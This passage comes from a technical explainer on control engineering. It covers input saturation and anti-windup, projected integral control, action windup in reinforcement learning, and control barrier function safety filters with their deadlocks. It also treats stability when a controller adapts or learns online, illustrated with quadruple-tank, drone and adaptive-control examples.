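$$G=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{bmatrix}$$

and the set points $(1,0)$. The required action is $G^{-1}(1,0)^\top\approx(5.3,\,-4.7)$, but suppose each input must stay between −3 and 3. If the controller clips each input separately, the action becomes $(3,-3)$ and the outputs settle at $(0.3,-0.3)$. The second variable was already at its target, and the controller has pushed it off. If the controller instead shrinks the whole action by the same factor, to $(3,-2.7)$, the outputs settle at $(0.57,\,0)$. The first variable still falls short, but the second stays on target.

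Integral action may or may not correct the clipped result, depending on how the integrators are connected to the inputs. Suppose two integrators feed a decoupler, so that the command is $G^{-1}s$. When the outputs are $(0.3,-0.3)$, the remaining errors of 0.7 and 0.3 drive both commands further beyond their limits, so the outputs don't change. With two separate integral loops, the second loop raises its own input from −3 to −2.7 and returns its variable to zero, while the first loop winds up.

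*Projection* prevents the windup in both designs. At each step the controller moves its integrators in the direction of the error. If the resulting action would exceed a limit, the controller replaces the integrators' values with the nearest ones that respect every limit. Simpson-Porco (2021), in *Low-Gain Stability of Projected Integral Control for Input-Constrained Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, writes this as

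$$\eta_{k+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\eta_k+\lambda\,\mathrm{Proj}\!\left(\eta_k+\frac{T_s}{T_i}\,e_k\right), \qquad u_k = K\eta_k .$$

Here $\eta$ holds the integrators' values, $T_s$ is the time between steps, $T_i$ sets the speed of integration, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, slows the update further. The matrix $K$ converts the integrators' values into inputs, so it also determines which compromise the loop settles on.

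| Controller | Final action | Final outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupler, each input clipped | $(3,\,-3)$ | $(0.3,\,-0.3)$ |
| Decoupler, whole action scaled | $(3,\,-2.7)$ | $(0.57,\,0)$ |
| Projection with separate loops, $K=I$ | $(3,\,-2.7)$ | $(0.57,\,0)$ |
| Projection with a decoupler, $K=G^{-1}$ | $(3,\,-2.49)$ | $(0.76,\,0.21)$ |

The last row brings the outputs as close as possible to $(1,0)$ in Euclidean distance, but it moves the second variable off target. The better result depends on which variable matters more. Policies usually clip each output separately, as in the first row. But a policy trained with the limits in place can learn a better combination. The reward determines which one, and a reward that weights both squared errors equally favours the last row.

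### The low-gain theorem

Simpson-Porco proves that projected integral control is stable under three conditions:

1. Every constant input in the allowed range leads to an exponentially stable equilibrium, and the plant's equations are smooth enough.
2. The steady outputs rise with the integrators' values in the sense of strong monotonicity. If $\bar y(\eta)$ denotes the outputs at which the plant settles when $\eta$ is constant, then $(\bar y(\eta)-\bar y(\eta'))^\top(\eta-\eta') \ge \mu\,\|\eta-\eta'\|^2$ for some $\mu>0$. They must also change by at most $L$ times the change in $\eta$. (The theorem allows a weighted version of both requirements.)
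3. Integration is slow enough, which means $T_i > T_sL^2/(2\mu)$ and a sufficiently small $\lambda$.

The loop then has an exponentially stable equilibrium for every constant disturbance in the range considered. If the equilibrium action is strictly within the limits, the equilibrium error is zero. Otherwise the integrators stay at a limit, and the error only pushes them further in that direction.

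The proof uses the sum of two Lyapunov functions. One measures how far the integrators are from their final values, and the other measures how far the plant is from the steady state for the current input. When $\lambda$ is small, the plant settles much faster than the integrators move, so the sum decreases. The theorem guarantees recovery only from plant states near the equilibrium.

For the gain matrix above, two separate loops have $\mu=0.1$ and $L=1.9$, so $T_i$ must exceed about 18 time steps. With an exact decoupler, $\mu=L=1$ and the bound falls to half a time step. For the plant with equal signs from the discussion of coupling, the original pairing fails even the weighted version of the second condition, which matches the earlier result that those loops diverge at every gain.

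Simpson-Porco's example is the quadruple-tank process, with a limit on each pump and another on their combined flow. With $K$ chosen as a decoupler, each steady level is $\eta_i^2/(2g)$ and depends only on its own integrator. The slope of the level with respect to $\eta_i$ falls to zero as a tank empties, so the proof must exclude nearly empty tanks. In simulation, the levels reached the first two pairs of set points exactly. The next two pairs required more flow than the limits allowed, and the levels settled at a compromise without windup. The monotonicity condition concerns only steady states, so a right-half-plane zero does not violate it, although such a zero requires slow integration.

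### Adding an integrator around a learned policy

The theorem allows the plant to contain a stabilising inner controller, which can be a network. The integrators then adjust the network's set points, as in the proposed remedy for the drone. Engineers can check the theorem's conditions in principle, but this is harder than a single stability proof.

The first condition covers many equilibria, one for each combination of set points and disturbances. A verifier can treat these quantities as extra coordinates. For the four tanks, two set points and one disturbance would bring the total to seven dimensions, close to the eight states that Wei and colleagues handled. A contracting closed loop meets most of the condition by design, because all its trajectories approach a single equilibrium under a constant input. Barbara and colleagues' networks provide such loops for linear plants.

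The second condition requires bounds on how the settled outputs respond to the adjusted set points. Engineers can calculate this response at each equilibrium from the linearised loop, but they then have to bound it over the whole range. Simpson-Porco refers to a semidefinite-programming method for doing so. If the network's output saturates, the settled outputs may stop responding to the set points, in which case $\mu$ drops to zero and the theorem no longer applies.

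Without an accurate model, engineers can only change the set points in experiments and record where the outputs settle. The drone lacked such a model, since its measured aerodynamic forces differed considerably from the predicted ones. Its successful flight shows that shifting the commands can work, but not that an automatic version would be stable.

For passive plants, Vanspranghe, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Integral Control of Impedance Passive Nonlinear Systems*, give conditions under which projected integral control is stable from every starting state, with no upper limit on the integral gain. The four tanks are not passive, so they still need the low-gain version.

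### Windup during training

A policy can show a form of windup even if it has no integrator. During training, many algorithms sample an action from the policy's normal distribution and clip it to the actuator's limit. If large actions earn more reward in some state, training raises the distribution's mean. Every action beyond the limit has the same effect on the plant, so the mean can drift far past the limit.

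Suppose the limit is 1 and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.2. Half the sampled actions fall below the limit when the mean is 1, 2.3% when it is 1.4, and about 0.1% when it is 1.6. At that point the algorithm almost never tries an action below the limit, so it gets little evidence that one might be better.

Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, call this *action windup*. Passing the action through $\tanh$ does not prevent it, because the input to $\tanh$ can grow without limit while the output barely changes. With actions scaled so that the limits are −1 and 1, they add a penalty for each mean $\mu_j$,

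$$c\,\max\big(|\mu_j|-0.9,\;0\big)^2,$$

and adjust the weight $c$ automatically during training. On a simulated space-shuttle re-entry, the average return was 34.67 with the penalty and 28.65 without it. Over 1,000 test flights, the policy trained with the penalty always met the required final conditions, while the other missed them seven times. Without the penalty, the mean drifted past the limit in several parts of the trajectory and never came back during training.

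This evidence comes from one simulated task, and there is no theorem on how much the penalty helps in general. The drift happens in the network's weights, so it stops when training stops. Multipliers that accumulate constraint violations during training can wind up in a similar way.

### Windup in a network's memory

A recurrent policy retains memory during operation, so it can wind up like an integrator. Sarhadi describes windup as a mismatch between a controller's internal state and the input the plant receives, and notes that any controller with slow or unstable internal dynamics can wind up. A recurrent network that has learned to accumulate errors has slow internal dynamics. Feeding the network the action that the actuator delivered, instead of the one the network commanded, gives it the information that back-calculation uses. The network must still learn to use that information, and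 no general theorem guarantees that it will.

*Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) examines which networks can integrate. A PID controller is exactly a recurrent network with two linear memory cells, one for the accumulated error and one for the last error. A standard LSTM, a common recurrent network with bounded outputs, cannot reproduce an integrator for all time, because a constant nonzero error makes the integral grow without bound. Since real actuators are also bounded, this growth matters less than the need for the memory to hold its value indefinitely when the error is zero. A network trained on short runs may learn to hold that value only for about the length of those runs.

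Félix-Arredondo and colleagues therefore keep the integrator explicit and add a trained recurrent network to its output. When added to a carefully tuned PID controller, the network reduced the cost by 1.9% to 3.5% on simulated plants held out of training. From generic starting gains, it missed their target of a 5% improvement on all three types of plant.

An explicit integrator also avoids a conflict in networks that are stable by design. Contraction makes any windup in a network decay at a guaranteed rate, but it also rules out an exact integrator, because two integrators that start one unit apart and receive the same inputs stay one unit apart. In Barbara and colleagues' design, the model that runs beside the network must therefore provide exact offset removal, which requires the exact steady gain described earlier.

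## Can barrier functions keep several variables within limits at once?

Integral action determines where a loop settles, but a tank can still overflow before the loop settles. Penalties in the reward make such violations rarer but don't rule them out. A *control barrier function* can rule them out by turning each limit into a condition that every action must meet. This requires a model of the plant and, at every state, an action that meets all the conditions at once. With several limits, such an action may not exist.

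### A limit as a condition on the action

Write the plant as $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $f$ is its motion without control and $g$ gives the effect of the inputs. Choose a smooth function $b(x)$ that is positive within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. (Most papers write $h$, which here stands for water levels.) It is a control barrier function if, for some $\alpha>0$, every allowed state has at least one action with

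$$\dot b=\nabla b^\top\big(f+gu\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,b .$$

This *rate condition* lets $b$ fall, but more and more slowly as the limit approaches, and not at all once the state is there. For the brim of tank 3, which is 20 cm high, $b=20-h_3$ and the condition becomes

$$(1-\gamma_2)k_2v_2\ \le\ q_3+\alpha A_3(20-h_3).$$

Pump 2 may fill the tank faster than the tank drains while there is room, but when the tank is full, the inflow cannot exceed the outflow. A small $\alpha$ restricts the pump early, and a large one lets the level rise quickly until it is close to the top.

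Suppose the actions meet the condition at every allowed state and just beyond the limit. Then $e^{\alpha t}b$ never falls, because its derivative is $e^{\alpha t}(\dot b+\alpha b)\ge0$. It follows that

$$b(x(t))\ \ge\ b(x(0))\,e^{-\alpha t}\ \ge\ 0 .$$

A system that starts within the limit therefore stays within it, a property called *forward invariance*.

Sometimes the action has no immediate effect on $\dot b$. A drone's thrust, for example, changes its vertical acceleration, and its height changes only later. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, handle such plants with a condition on a higher derivative, which in their drone example is $\ddot b+2\dot b+b\ge0$. Applying the argument above twice, first to $\dot b+b$ and then to $b$, proves that $b$ stays positive, provided that $\dot b+b\ge0$ also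 holds at the start. If $b$ is the distance to a ceiling in metres, a drone that starts 1 metre below it must initially be climbing at no more than 1 metre a second.

### The safety filter

A *safety filter* takes the policy's proposed action $\hat u$ and finds the nearest action that meets the rate condition:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u-\hat u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b^\top(f+gu)\ge-\alpha b .$$

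This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. With one constraint there is an explicit formula, which Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give in a slightly more general form. Let $d=g^\top\nabla b$ be the direction in which the action raises $\dot b$ fastest, and let $m=\nabla b^\top(f+g\hat u)+\alpha b$ be the margin by which the proposal meets the condition. Then

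$$u=\hat u+\frac{\max(0,-m)}{\|d\|^2}\,d .$$

Donti and colleagues used this projection to keep a Lyapunov function decreasing. Here it is applied to the rate condition. When the margin is negative, the projection adds just enough of $d$ to bring it to zero.

The policy enters the formula only through $\hat u$, which the invariance argument doesn't use. The system therefore stays within the limit whether the network is well trained, has random weights or has memory. The policy only has to be regular enough for the closed-loop equations to have exactly one solution from each starting state. *Local Lipschitz continuity*, a cap on how fast the output can change within any bounded region, is sufficient, and networks built from $\tanh$ or ReLU have it. The filter must have it too, but can lose it where $d$ is close to zero and $m$ is negative, because the correction then becomes enormous. Mestres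 and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that, at every allowed state, some action meets the rate condition with some margin.

The proof depends on $f$, $g$ and $b$, so an engineer can retrain the policy without repeating the proof. By contrast, a Lyapunov function found for one set of weights may not work for another.

### Two limits and one pump

At the harder of the two valve settings compared earlier, pump 1 sends 43% of its water to tank 1 and 57% to tank 4. Suppose the level in tank 1 must not fall below 12.4 cm and tank 4 must not overflow. Consider the moment when tank 1 is at its lower limit, tank 4 is full and tank 3 is empty. Tank 1 loses about 11.1 cubic centimetres a second, and tank 4 loses about 11.3. With $F_1$ for the flow from pump 1, the two rate conditions are

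$$0.43F_1-11.1\ge0,\qquad 11.3-0.57F_1\ge0 .$$

The first condition requires a flow of at least 26 and the second a flow of at most 20, so no pump setting satisfies both. Adjusting $\alpha$ doesn't help, because both barrier functions are zero at this state. Pump 2 can't help in time either, because its water reaches tank 1 only as tank 3 fills. The engineer has to exclude this state from the allowed set, along with every state that unavoidably leads to it.

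There is a general test for such conflicts. Every rate condition has the form $c_i+d_i^\top u\ge0$. At a given state, the conditions are *compatible* exactly when

$$\sum_i\lambda_id_i=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sum_i\lambda_ic_i\ge0$$

for all weights $\lambda_i\ge0$. One direction is easy to see. If some action met all the conditions, their weighted sum would be at least zero, and when the $d_i$ terms cancel, that sum contains only the $c_i$. The other direction is a classical result on linear inequalities, Farkas' lemma. In the tanks, the weights 0.57 and 0.43 cancel $F_1$ and leave about −1.5, which proves the conflict without a search over pump flows.

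### Upper and lower limits on every output

The test applies to one state at a time. Cohen and colleagues found a class of problems in which the conditions are compatible at every state where the theorem applies. The plant has as many inputs as outputs, and each output $y_i$ has a lower limit $\underline y_i$ and an upper limit $\bar y_i$. If the inputs affect the first derivatives directly, the conditions are

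$$-\alpha(y_i-\underline y_i)\ \le\ \dot y_i\ \le\ \alpha(\bar y_i-y_i).$$

Each $\dot y_i$ must lie in an interval of width $\alpha(\bar y_i-\underline y_i)$, which is always positive. Let $D(x)$ be the matrix of the inputs' effects on these derivatives. If $D$ is invertible, the controller can choose all the derivatives independently and place each one in its interval. For outputs that respond more slowly, Cohen and colleagues apply the same argument to the first derivative that an input affects. They also prove that the filter is locally Lipschitz. If the filter measures the size of a correction by $\|D(u-\hat u)\|$, each output gets its own explicit formula and no optimiser has to run during operation. They note that aerospace requirements often prohibit optimisers in the control loop.

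The levels in the two lower tanks meet the condition at both valve settings, since each pump feeds one of them directly. But the theorem does not cover the upper tanks. At the harder setting, their levels diverge while the pumps hold the lower levels constant, so a filter that holds both lower levels at their limits could flood an upper tank. Adding limits for the upper tanks makes four outputs for two pumps, and the theorem no longer applies. The conflict over pump 1 is one result of this shortage of inputs. The drone has the same problem, because limits on height and tilt use up both of its inputs, so Cohen and colleagues could not bound its horizontal position in the same way.

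### When the actuators are limited too

The theorem also assumes that the inputs can be as large as necessary. Cohen and colleagues say that their results do not account for input bounds, but that numerical methods for computing the allowed set often can.

Suppose tank 1 has an upper limit of 15 cm, tank 3 stands at 18 cm, and their holes are the same size. When tank 1 is at its limit, water flows in from tank 3 faster than it drains out. The level passes 15 cm even with pump 1 off, and the filter's formula would require the pump to run backwards. Limiting tank 3 to 15 cm as well solves the problem, because with both pumps off, tank 3 can then never supply more water than tank 1 loses at its limit. Both upper limits are therefore compatible if $\alpha$ is not too small.

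The general remedy is again to shrink the allowed set until every state in it has an action within the actuators' range that meets all the conditions. In a plant that is unstable without control, the recoverable region derived earlier is an upper bound on that set. Actuator limits are also linear inequalities in $u$, so engineers can add them to the compatibility test, but they must then check the result over the whole set.

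### Within the limits but stuck

A filter can keep every variable within its limits and still prevent the plant from reaching its set points. Mestres and colleagues studied policies that, without a filter, bring the plant to the target from every starting state. They showed that adding a filter can create new equilibria, cycles and trajectories that grow without bound.

The new equilibria solve an algebraic equation. Write $f_\pi=f+g\pi$ for the motion under the unfiltered policy. In the simplest version of the filter, a state $x^*$ is an undesired equilibrium exactly when

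$$b(x^*)=0,\qquad f_\pi(x^*)=-\kappa\,g g^\top\nabla b(x^*)\quad\text{for some }\kappa>0 .$$

At these equilibria, the policy pushes against the limit and the filter cancels the whole push. They lie on the boundary because an active filter makes $\dot b$ exactly $-\alpha b$, and $\dot b$ is zero at rest, so $b$ must be zero too. This condition does not depend on the constant $\alpha$, so tuning it cannot remove the equilibria.

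Consider a point that moves in the plane with $\dot x=u$ and the policy $u=-x$, which heads straight for the origin. The forbidden region is a disc of radius 2 centred at $(0,4)$, so $b=\|x-(0,4)\|^2-4$. The equation becomes

$$-x=-2\kappa\,\big(x-(0,4)\big).$$

The equilibrium must therefore lie on the line through the origin and the centre, which meets the disc's edge at $(0,6)$ and $(0,2)$. At $(0,6)$, $\kappa=1.5$, so the point gets stuck there, directly behind the disc. At $(0,2)$, $\kappa=-0.5$, which is not allowed, because the policy already moves the point away from the disc there. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) found the same stuck point in simulation in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*.

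To see whether it attracts nearby states, let $\varphi$ be the angle from the top of the disc and $r$ the distance from its centre. The filter pushes only outwards from the centre, so the policy alone determines the angle:

$$r\,\dot\varphi=4\sin\varphi .$$

Any nonzero angle grows, so a state that starts on the edge one degree from the top slides round the disc in about 2.7 time units and then heads straight for the target. Only states that start exactly on the line behind the disc get stuck. They stop at a *saddle*, an equilibrium that attracts along one line and repels elsewhere. In practice, noise would soon push the state away from it.

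No continuous controller can do better than this and bring every start to the target, because a bounded forbidden region makes it topologically impossible. But a policy can do much worse. Suppose it corrects the first variable five times as fast, $u=(-5x_1,\,-x_2)$. Without the filter it still reaches the origin from everywhere. On the edge of the disc, however,

$$2\dot\varphi=\sin\varphi\,(4-8\cos\varphi),$$

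which pulls the state back towards the top whenever it is within 60 degrees of it. The stuck point is now stable, with saddles on either side at about $(\pm1.7,\,5)$. The fast correction of $x_1$ returns the state to the line behind the disc before it can slide round. For this disc, the formulas of Mestres and colleagues put the threshold at a speed ratio of 3.

### Deadlock in a corner

An obstacle is not necessary. Limits on regulated variables usually enclose a convex region around the set points, with a clear straight path to the target from every state. Mestres and colleagues give an example that gets stuck even so. The plant is again $\dot x=u$, the policy is

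$$u=(-5x_1+8x_2,\ -2x_1+3x_2),$$

and the allowed set is a disc of radius $\sqrt{10}$ centred at $(0,2)$, which contains the target at the origin. The filtered loop has a stable equilibrium at $(3,3)$. The policy's velocity there is $(9,3)$, directly out of the disc. Its cross-terms take the state further from the target before bringing it back, and the limit blocks that detour.

Separate limits on the two variables can also make the plant get stuck. If both must stay between −1 and 1, the policy's velocity at the corner $(1,1)$ is $(3,1)$. Without the filter, the variables would rise to about 1.9 and 1.2 and then return to zero. The filter holds both at 1, and nearby states converge to the corner. Any policy velocity that pushes against both limits is enough to cause this at a corner, whereas on a smooth edge the velocity must be exactly perpendicular to the edge for this plant to get stuck.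 Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, derive the general equation for such points, with one nonnegative multiplier for each active limit, and a criterion for their stability.

These deadlocks can occur even when Cohen and colleagues' bound on the tracking error holds. For a suitable policy and a bounded allowed set, they prove that the error eventually stays below a multiple of the filter's largest correction. In the corner that correction is permanent, so the bound allows a permanent error. An integral term in the policy would keep accumulating this error. Anti-windup therefore has to compare the policy's command with the filter's output, as well as with what the actuator delivers.

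### Runaway and cycles

A one-sided limit can make convergence impossible for every controller. Take

$$\dot x_1=u,\qquad \dot x_2=x_1+x_2,\qquad x_1\ge-1 .$$

To bring $x_2$ down from 2, the controller has to move $x_1$ below −2, which the limit forbids, so $x_2$ grows forever. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear plant with fewer inputs than states has some limit with this effect. Adding the limit $x_2\le3$ would not help, because at $x_2=3$ the state $x_2$ rises at a rate of at least 2 whatever $u$ is, so the two limits cannot both hold. But if the forbidden region is bounded, then for any given bounded set of starting points, a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the trajectories bounded.

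A large enough $\alpha$ also rules out cycles in the plane, provided the forbidden states form finitely many connected regions, but it does not in three dimensions. Mestres and colleagues construct a plant that is stable without control and place a forbidden ball of radius 1 at $(2,0,0)$. The plant pulls $x_2$ and $x_3$ towards zero six times as fast as $x_1$ while slowly rotating them. On one ring behind the ball, the filter cancels all motion except the rotation, so the state circles indefinitely. Unlike the joint oscillation of coupled loops, this cycle does not arise from one loop reacting late to another. The cycle repels nearby states along the ball's surface. By the same calculation as for the disc, a state that starts slightly closer to the axis ends at a stable stuck point at $(3,0,0)$, and one that starts slightly further out escapes. The stuck point is therefore the greater practical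 danger in this example.

### Combining a Lyapunov function with a barrier

One possible remedy is to ask for stability and safety in the same program. Given a Lyapunov function $V$ that some controller can make fall everywhere, a *combined Lyapunov-barrier program* computes

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \tfrac12\|u\|^2+\tfrac12p\,\delta^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot V\le-V+\delta,\quad \dot b\ge-\alpha b .$$

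The slack $\delta$ allows $V$ to fall more slowly, or even to rise, when the limit requires it. The weight $p$ penalizes this slack. With one barrier function, the program always has a solution if the inputs are unlimited.

The slack creates equilibria of its own, well inside the limits. Tan and Dimarogonas give the example $\dot x=x+u$ with $V=\tfrac12\|x\|^2$. Away from the limits, the program's solution is

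$$u=-\frac{1.5\,\|x\|^2}{1/p+\|x\|^2}\,x .$$

Close to the target, this action is weaker than the plant's own growth, because a small slack carries a smaller penalty than a larger input. The state settles at a distance of $\sqrt{2/p}$ from the target, which is 1.4 for $p=1$ and 0.14 for $p=100$, so raising $p$ shrinks the offset but never removes it.

Their modified program starts from a policy $\hat u$ that already makes $V$ fall and penalises $\|u-\hat u\|^2$ instead of $\|u\|^2$, so it needs no slack away from the limits. Under a mild regularity condition, they prove that the limit still holds, that the target is the only equilibrium inside the allowed set, and that it is locally asymptotically stable. The stuck point at $(0,6)$ remains for every $p$. A neural network can serve as $\hat u$, but someone first has to prove that it makes $V$ fall.

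Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, change the Lyapunov function $V$ instead. They derive conditions under which the target is the combined program's only stable equilibrium, and they design a controller that smoothly reshapes $V$ to meet those conditions. The conditions apply when $V$ and the barrier function $b$ are quadratic and the plant is either linear or one that moves only when driven and can be driven in every direction.

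| Remedy | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a policy whose stuck points are all saddles | Solutions of the equilibrium equation | A thin set of starts gets stuck |
| Use a sublevel set of the policy's Lyapunov function as the allowed set | A proved Lyapunov function | The set may be much smaller than the limits permit |
| Combined program | $V$ and $b$ | The state may stop short of the target or at a limit |
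| Combined program around a stabilising policy | A policy that makes $V$ fall | The state may stop at a limit |
| Reshape $V$ | Quadratic functions and a suitable plant | Saddles remain |

The second remedy works because a policy that decreases $V$ never moves the state outward across a level surface of $V$, so the filter stays inactive. This remedy may be the most useful for regulation, because the set points usually lie well inside the limits and engineers may need the Lyapunov function anyway.

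Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar also describe a method in which neural networks predict how long the system would be deadlocked and adjust $\alpha$ during operation. For the plain filter, adjusting $\alpha$ can change which starting states lead to a stuck point, but the equilibrium equation shows that it cannot remove the point. Another method they discuss maps irregular forbidden regions to spheres that move to avoid the state. Mestres and colleagues found a hook-shaped region that creates a stable stuck point for every stabilising linear policy. They leave open whether a nonlinear policy could avoid it, so a neural network might have an advantage there.

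### Learning the barrier function

Engineers usually know the limits but not a valid barrier function, because with limited actuators some states within the limits are already lost. Researchers therefore train networks to represent $b$. Three properties then need proof:

- every state with $b\ge0$ respects the original limits
- the set of such states contains the set points
- every state in the set has a permitted action that meets the rate condition

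The last is the hardest, because it involves a choice of action at each state. If each input $u_j$ can range from $-\bar u_j$ to $\bar u_j$ independently, the best choice is known and the property reduces to

$$\nabla b^\top f+\sum_j|d_j|\,\bar u_j+\alpha b\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{wherever } b\ge0 .$$

The neural network verifiers described earlier can check an inequality of this form. With several barrier functions, the best action for one may violate another's condition, so the verifier has to check the conditions jointly.

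*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate check by building the proof into training. The method uses recorded single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and a known cap $L$ on how sharply the next state can change with the current state and action. It doesn't need the plant's equations. The sampled states form the corners of a mesh, made of triangles in two dimensions. The barrier function $W$ is linear on each triangle, and allowed states have $W\le0$. A ReLU network can represent any such function exactly.

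At every corner $x$ with next state $x^+$, training enforces

$$W(x^+)-\gamma W(x)+s\,L\,c<0 ,$$

where $\gamma\ge0$ may differ between triangles, $s$ caps the slope of $W$, and $c$ is the largest distance between the triangle's corners, counting differences in both state and action. For a state between the corners, blending their actions in the same proportions gives a permitted action. The term $sLc$ covers the most that $W$ at the next state could differ from the blend of its values at the corners. The inequality at finitely many samples therefore proves invariance for every state in the set. Since all the sampled actions respect the actuator limits, the resulting set accounts for them too.

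The guarantee is deterministic, whereas many methods that learn from data give only a probabilistic one. But it depends on $L$, and if an estimate of $L$ from data is too low, the proof fails without any sign in the samples. Strong and colleagues demonstrated the method on two-dimensional systems. At a fixed mesh fineness, the number of sampled states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as does the number of boxes a verifier checks.

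A filter that uses such a function still has to predict the next state to judge an action proposed by another policy. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, remove this need by learning a function $Q(x,u)$ of the state and the action together. If $Q(x,u)\le0$ at a state in the safe set, the next state is in the safe set too, so the filter only has to evaluate $Q$. One way to learn it is by reinforcement learning, from the equation

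$$Q(x,u)=\max\Big(\ell(x),\ \min_{u^+}Q(x^+,u^+)\Big),$$

where $\ell(x)\le0$ means that $x$ is within the limits. The smallest solution gives the worst value of $\ell$ that the best future actions would still allow. Learning may not converge to an exact solution, and He and colleagues state that this version has no formal guarantee. Their second version learns from a controller already known to be safe. It tightens the limits to allow for learning errors, and the original limits then hold as long as those errors stay below a known bound.

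## What happens to the guarantees while the agent is still learning?

Most of the stability proofs described so far hold for one setting of the network's weights. An agent that keeps learning on the running plant changes its weights in response to what it measures, so the weights become extra states of the closed loop:

$$\dot x = f(x,\pi_\theta(x)), \qquad \dot\theta = \eta\,\phi(x,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights, $\phi$ is the learning rule and $\eta$ the learning rate. A Lyapunov function for the first equation with $\theta$ fixed proves nothing about the pair.

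The loop can diverge even if every policy that the agent passes through is stable. Take a plant whose two inputs set the next state directly, so that a linear policy with weight matrix $W$ gives $x_{k+1}=Wx_k$, and let the learner alternate between

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0\\2&0.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have eigenvalues of 0.5, so under either policy alone, small errors eventually shrink by about half at each step. But each policy lets the error grow at first, and switching policies at every step repeats that growth, so the state can grow by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. If the learner keeps each policy for at least five steps, the state always converges.

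Slow learning therefore helps, and a short calculation shows how slow it has to be. Suppose every weight setting in some set $\Theta$ has its own Lyapunov function $V(x,\theta)$, which falls at a rate of at least $\alpha V$ while the weights are fixed. Suppose also that moving the weights changes it by at most $\kappa V$ per unit of distance. Then

$$\dot V \le -\big(\alpha-\kappa\|\dot\theta\|\big)V,$$

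so the state still converges if the weights move more slowly than $\alpha/\kappa$ and stay in $\Theta$.

Some guarantees hold however fast the network learns. The projection of Donti and colleagues and the safety filters described earlier work with any proposed action, so retraining the network does not affect them. The Lyapunov function for the monotone PI controllers of Cui and colleagues, however, contains the learned integral term, so an update can raise the function's value.

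### Gains that drifted until the loop failed

Adaptive control, in which a simple rule adjusts a controller's gains during operation, faced this problem decades before deep learning. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several such rules stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, then showed that even small dynamics missing from the model could make these controllers unstable.

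Their main example assumes the plant $\dot y=-y+2u$ and asks it to imitate the reference model $\dot y_M=-3y_M+3r$. The controller is $u=k_r r-ky$. With $e=y_M-y$, the gains adapt by

$$\dot k=-e\,y, \qquad \dot k_r=e\,r .$$

Perfect imitation needs $k=1$ and $k_r=1.5$. The proof includes the gains in the Lyapunov function:

$$V=\tfrac12e^2+(k-1)^2+(k_r-1.5)^2, \qquad \dot V=-3e^2 .$$

The terms with the gain errors cancel in $\dot V$, so $V$ never rises and the gains stay bounded. But the remaining terms contain only the error $e$, so nothing corrects wrong gains once $e$ is small.

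The real plant in the example also has a fast, well-damped lag that the model leaves out. Its transfer function is

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229} .$$

The second factor settles about fifteen times as fast as the first, and engineers routinely neglect such fast terms. When it is included, the loop is unstable for any fixed $k$ above 17.0, whereas the ideal model, which omits it, is stable for every positive gain.

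Now set $r=0$ and let the sensor read too high by a constant $d$. The reference model rests at zero, so the rule becomes $\dot k=(y+d)^2$, and the gain rises for as long as the reading is not exactly zero. Once the plant has settled, the reading is $d/(1+2k)$, which gives

$$\dot k=\frac{d^2}{(1+2k)^2} .$$

This formula gives $k=17$ after about 800 time units for the values that Rohrs and colleagues used, a starting gain of 0.65 and $d=3$. In their simulation, the output likewise settled for a long time with a small error while the gain rose slowly, and then the loop became unstable. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so failure would take a hundred times as long with a sensor error of 0.3.

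Oscillating disturbances cause the same drift. If the error and the signal that multiplies it contain sine waves of the same frequency, with amplitudes $a$ and $c$ and a phase difference $\varphi$, the product of these waves averages $\tfrac12ac\cos\varphi$. The gain integrates that average. At 16.1 radians per second, the loop also failed for a second reason. The plant and its unmodelled lag delay the response at that frequency by half a cycle, so the correction reinforces the error.

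### The repairs

The 1983 report concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. The journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) was milder and accepted adaptive control where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" guarantees stability. In a commentary printed with the journal version, Karl Johan Åström recommended monitoring whether the signals are informative enough to learn from. If they aren't, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting. Rohrs and colleagues warned that adding test signals does not always solve the problem, since the inputs that destabilised their example also pass the usual test for informative signals. The test signals must be strong at low frequencies, where the model is accurate.

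Another repair is to limit the gains. In the example, a cap of $k\le10$ would stop the drift well short of 17. The cap alone does not prove stability, because the gain still moves below it. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, give a proof for linear plants with fully measured states. They use a smoothed cap and rely on the loop behaving like a linear system while the gain is at its limit. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, leave the adaptive law unchanged and add a supervisor that decides whether to use each controller the law proposes, based on that controller's recent record. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists guaranteed robustness margins for adaptive systems among the later results, along with wide use in industry.

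Slow learning does not keep a learned policy stable unless its parameters are also confined to a stable set. In the drift example, slower adaptation only delays the failure, because the gain eventually leaves that set.

### Learning inside a certified set

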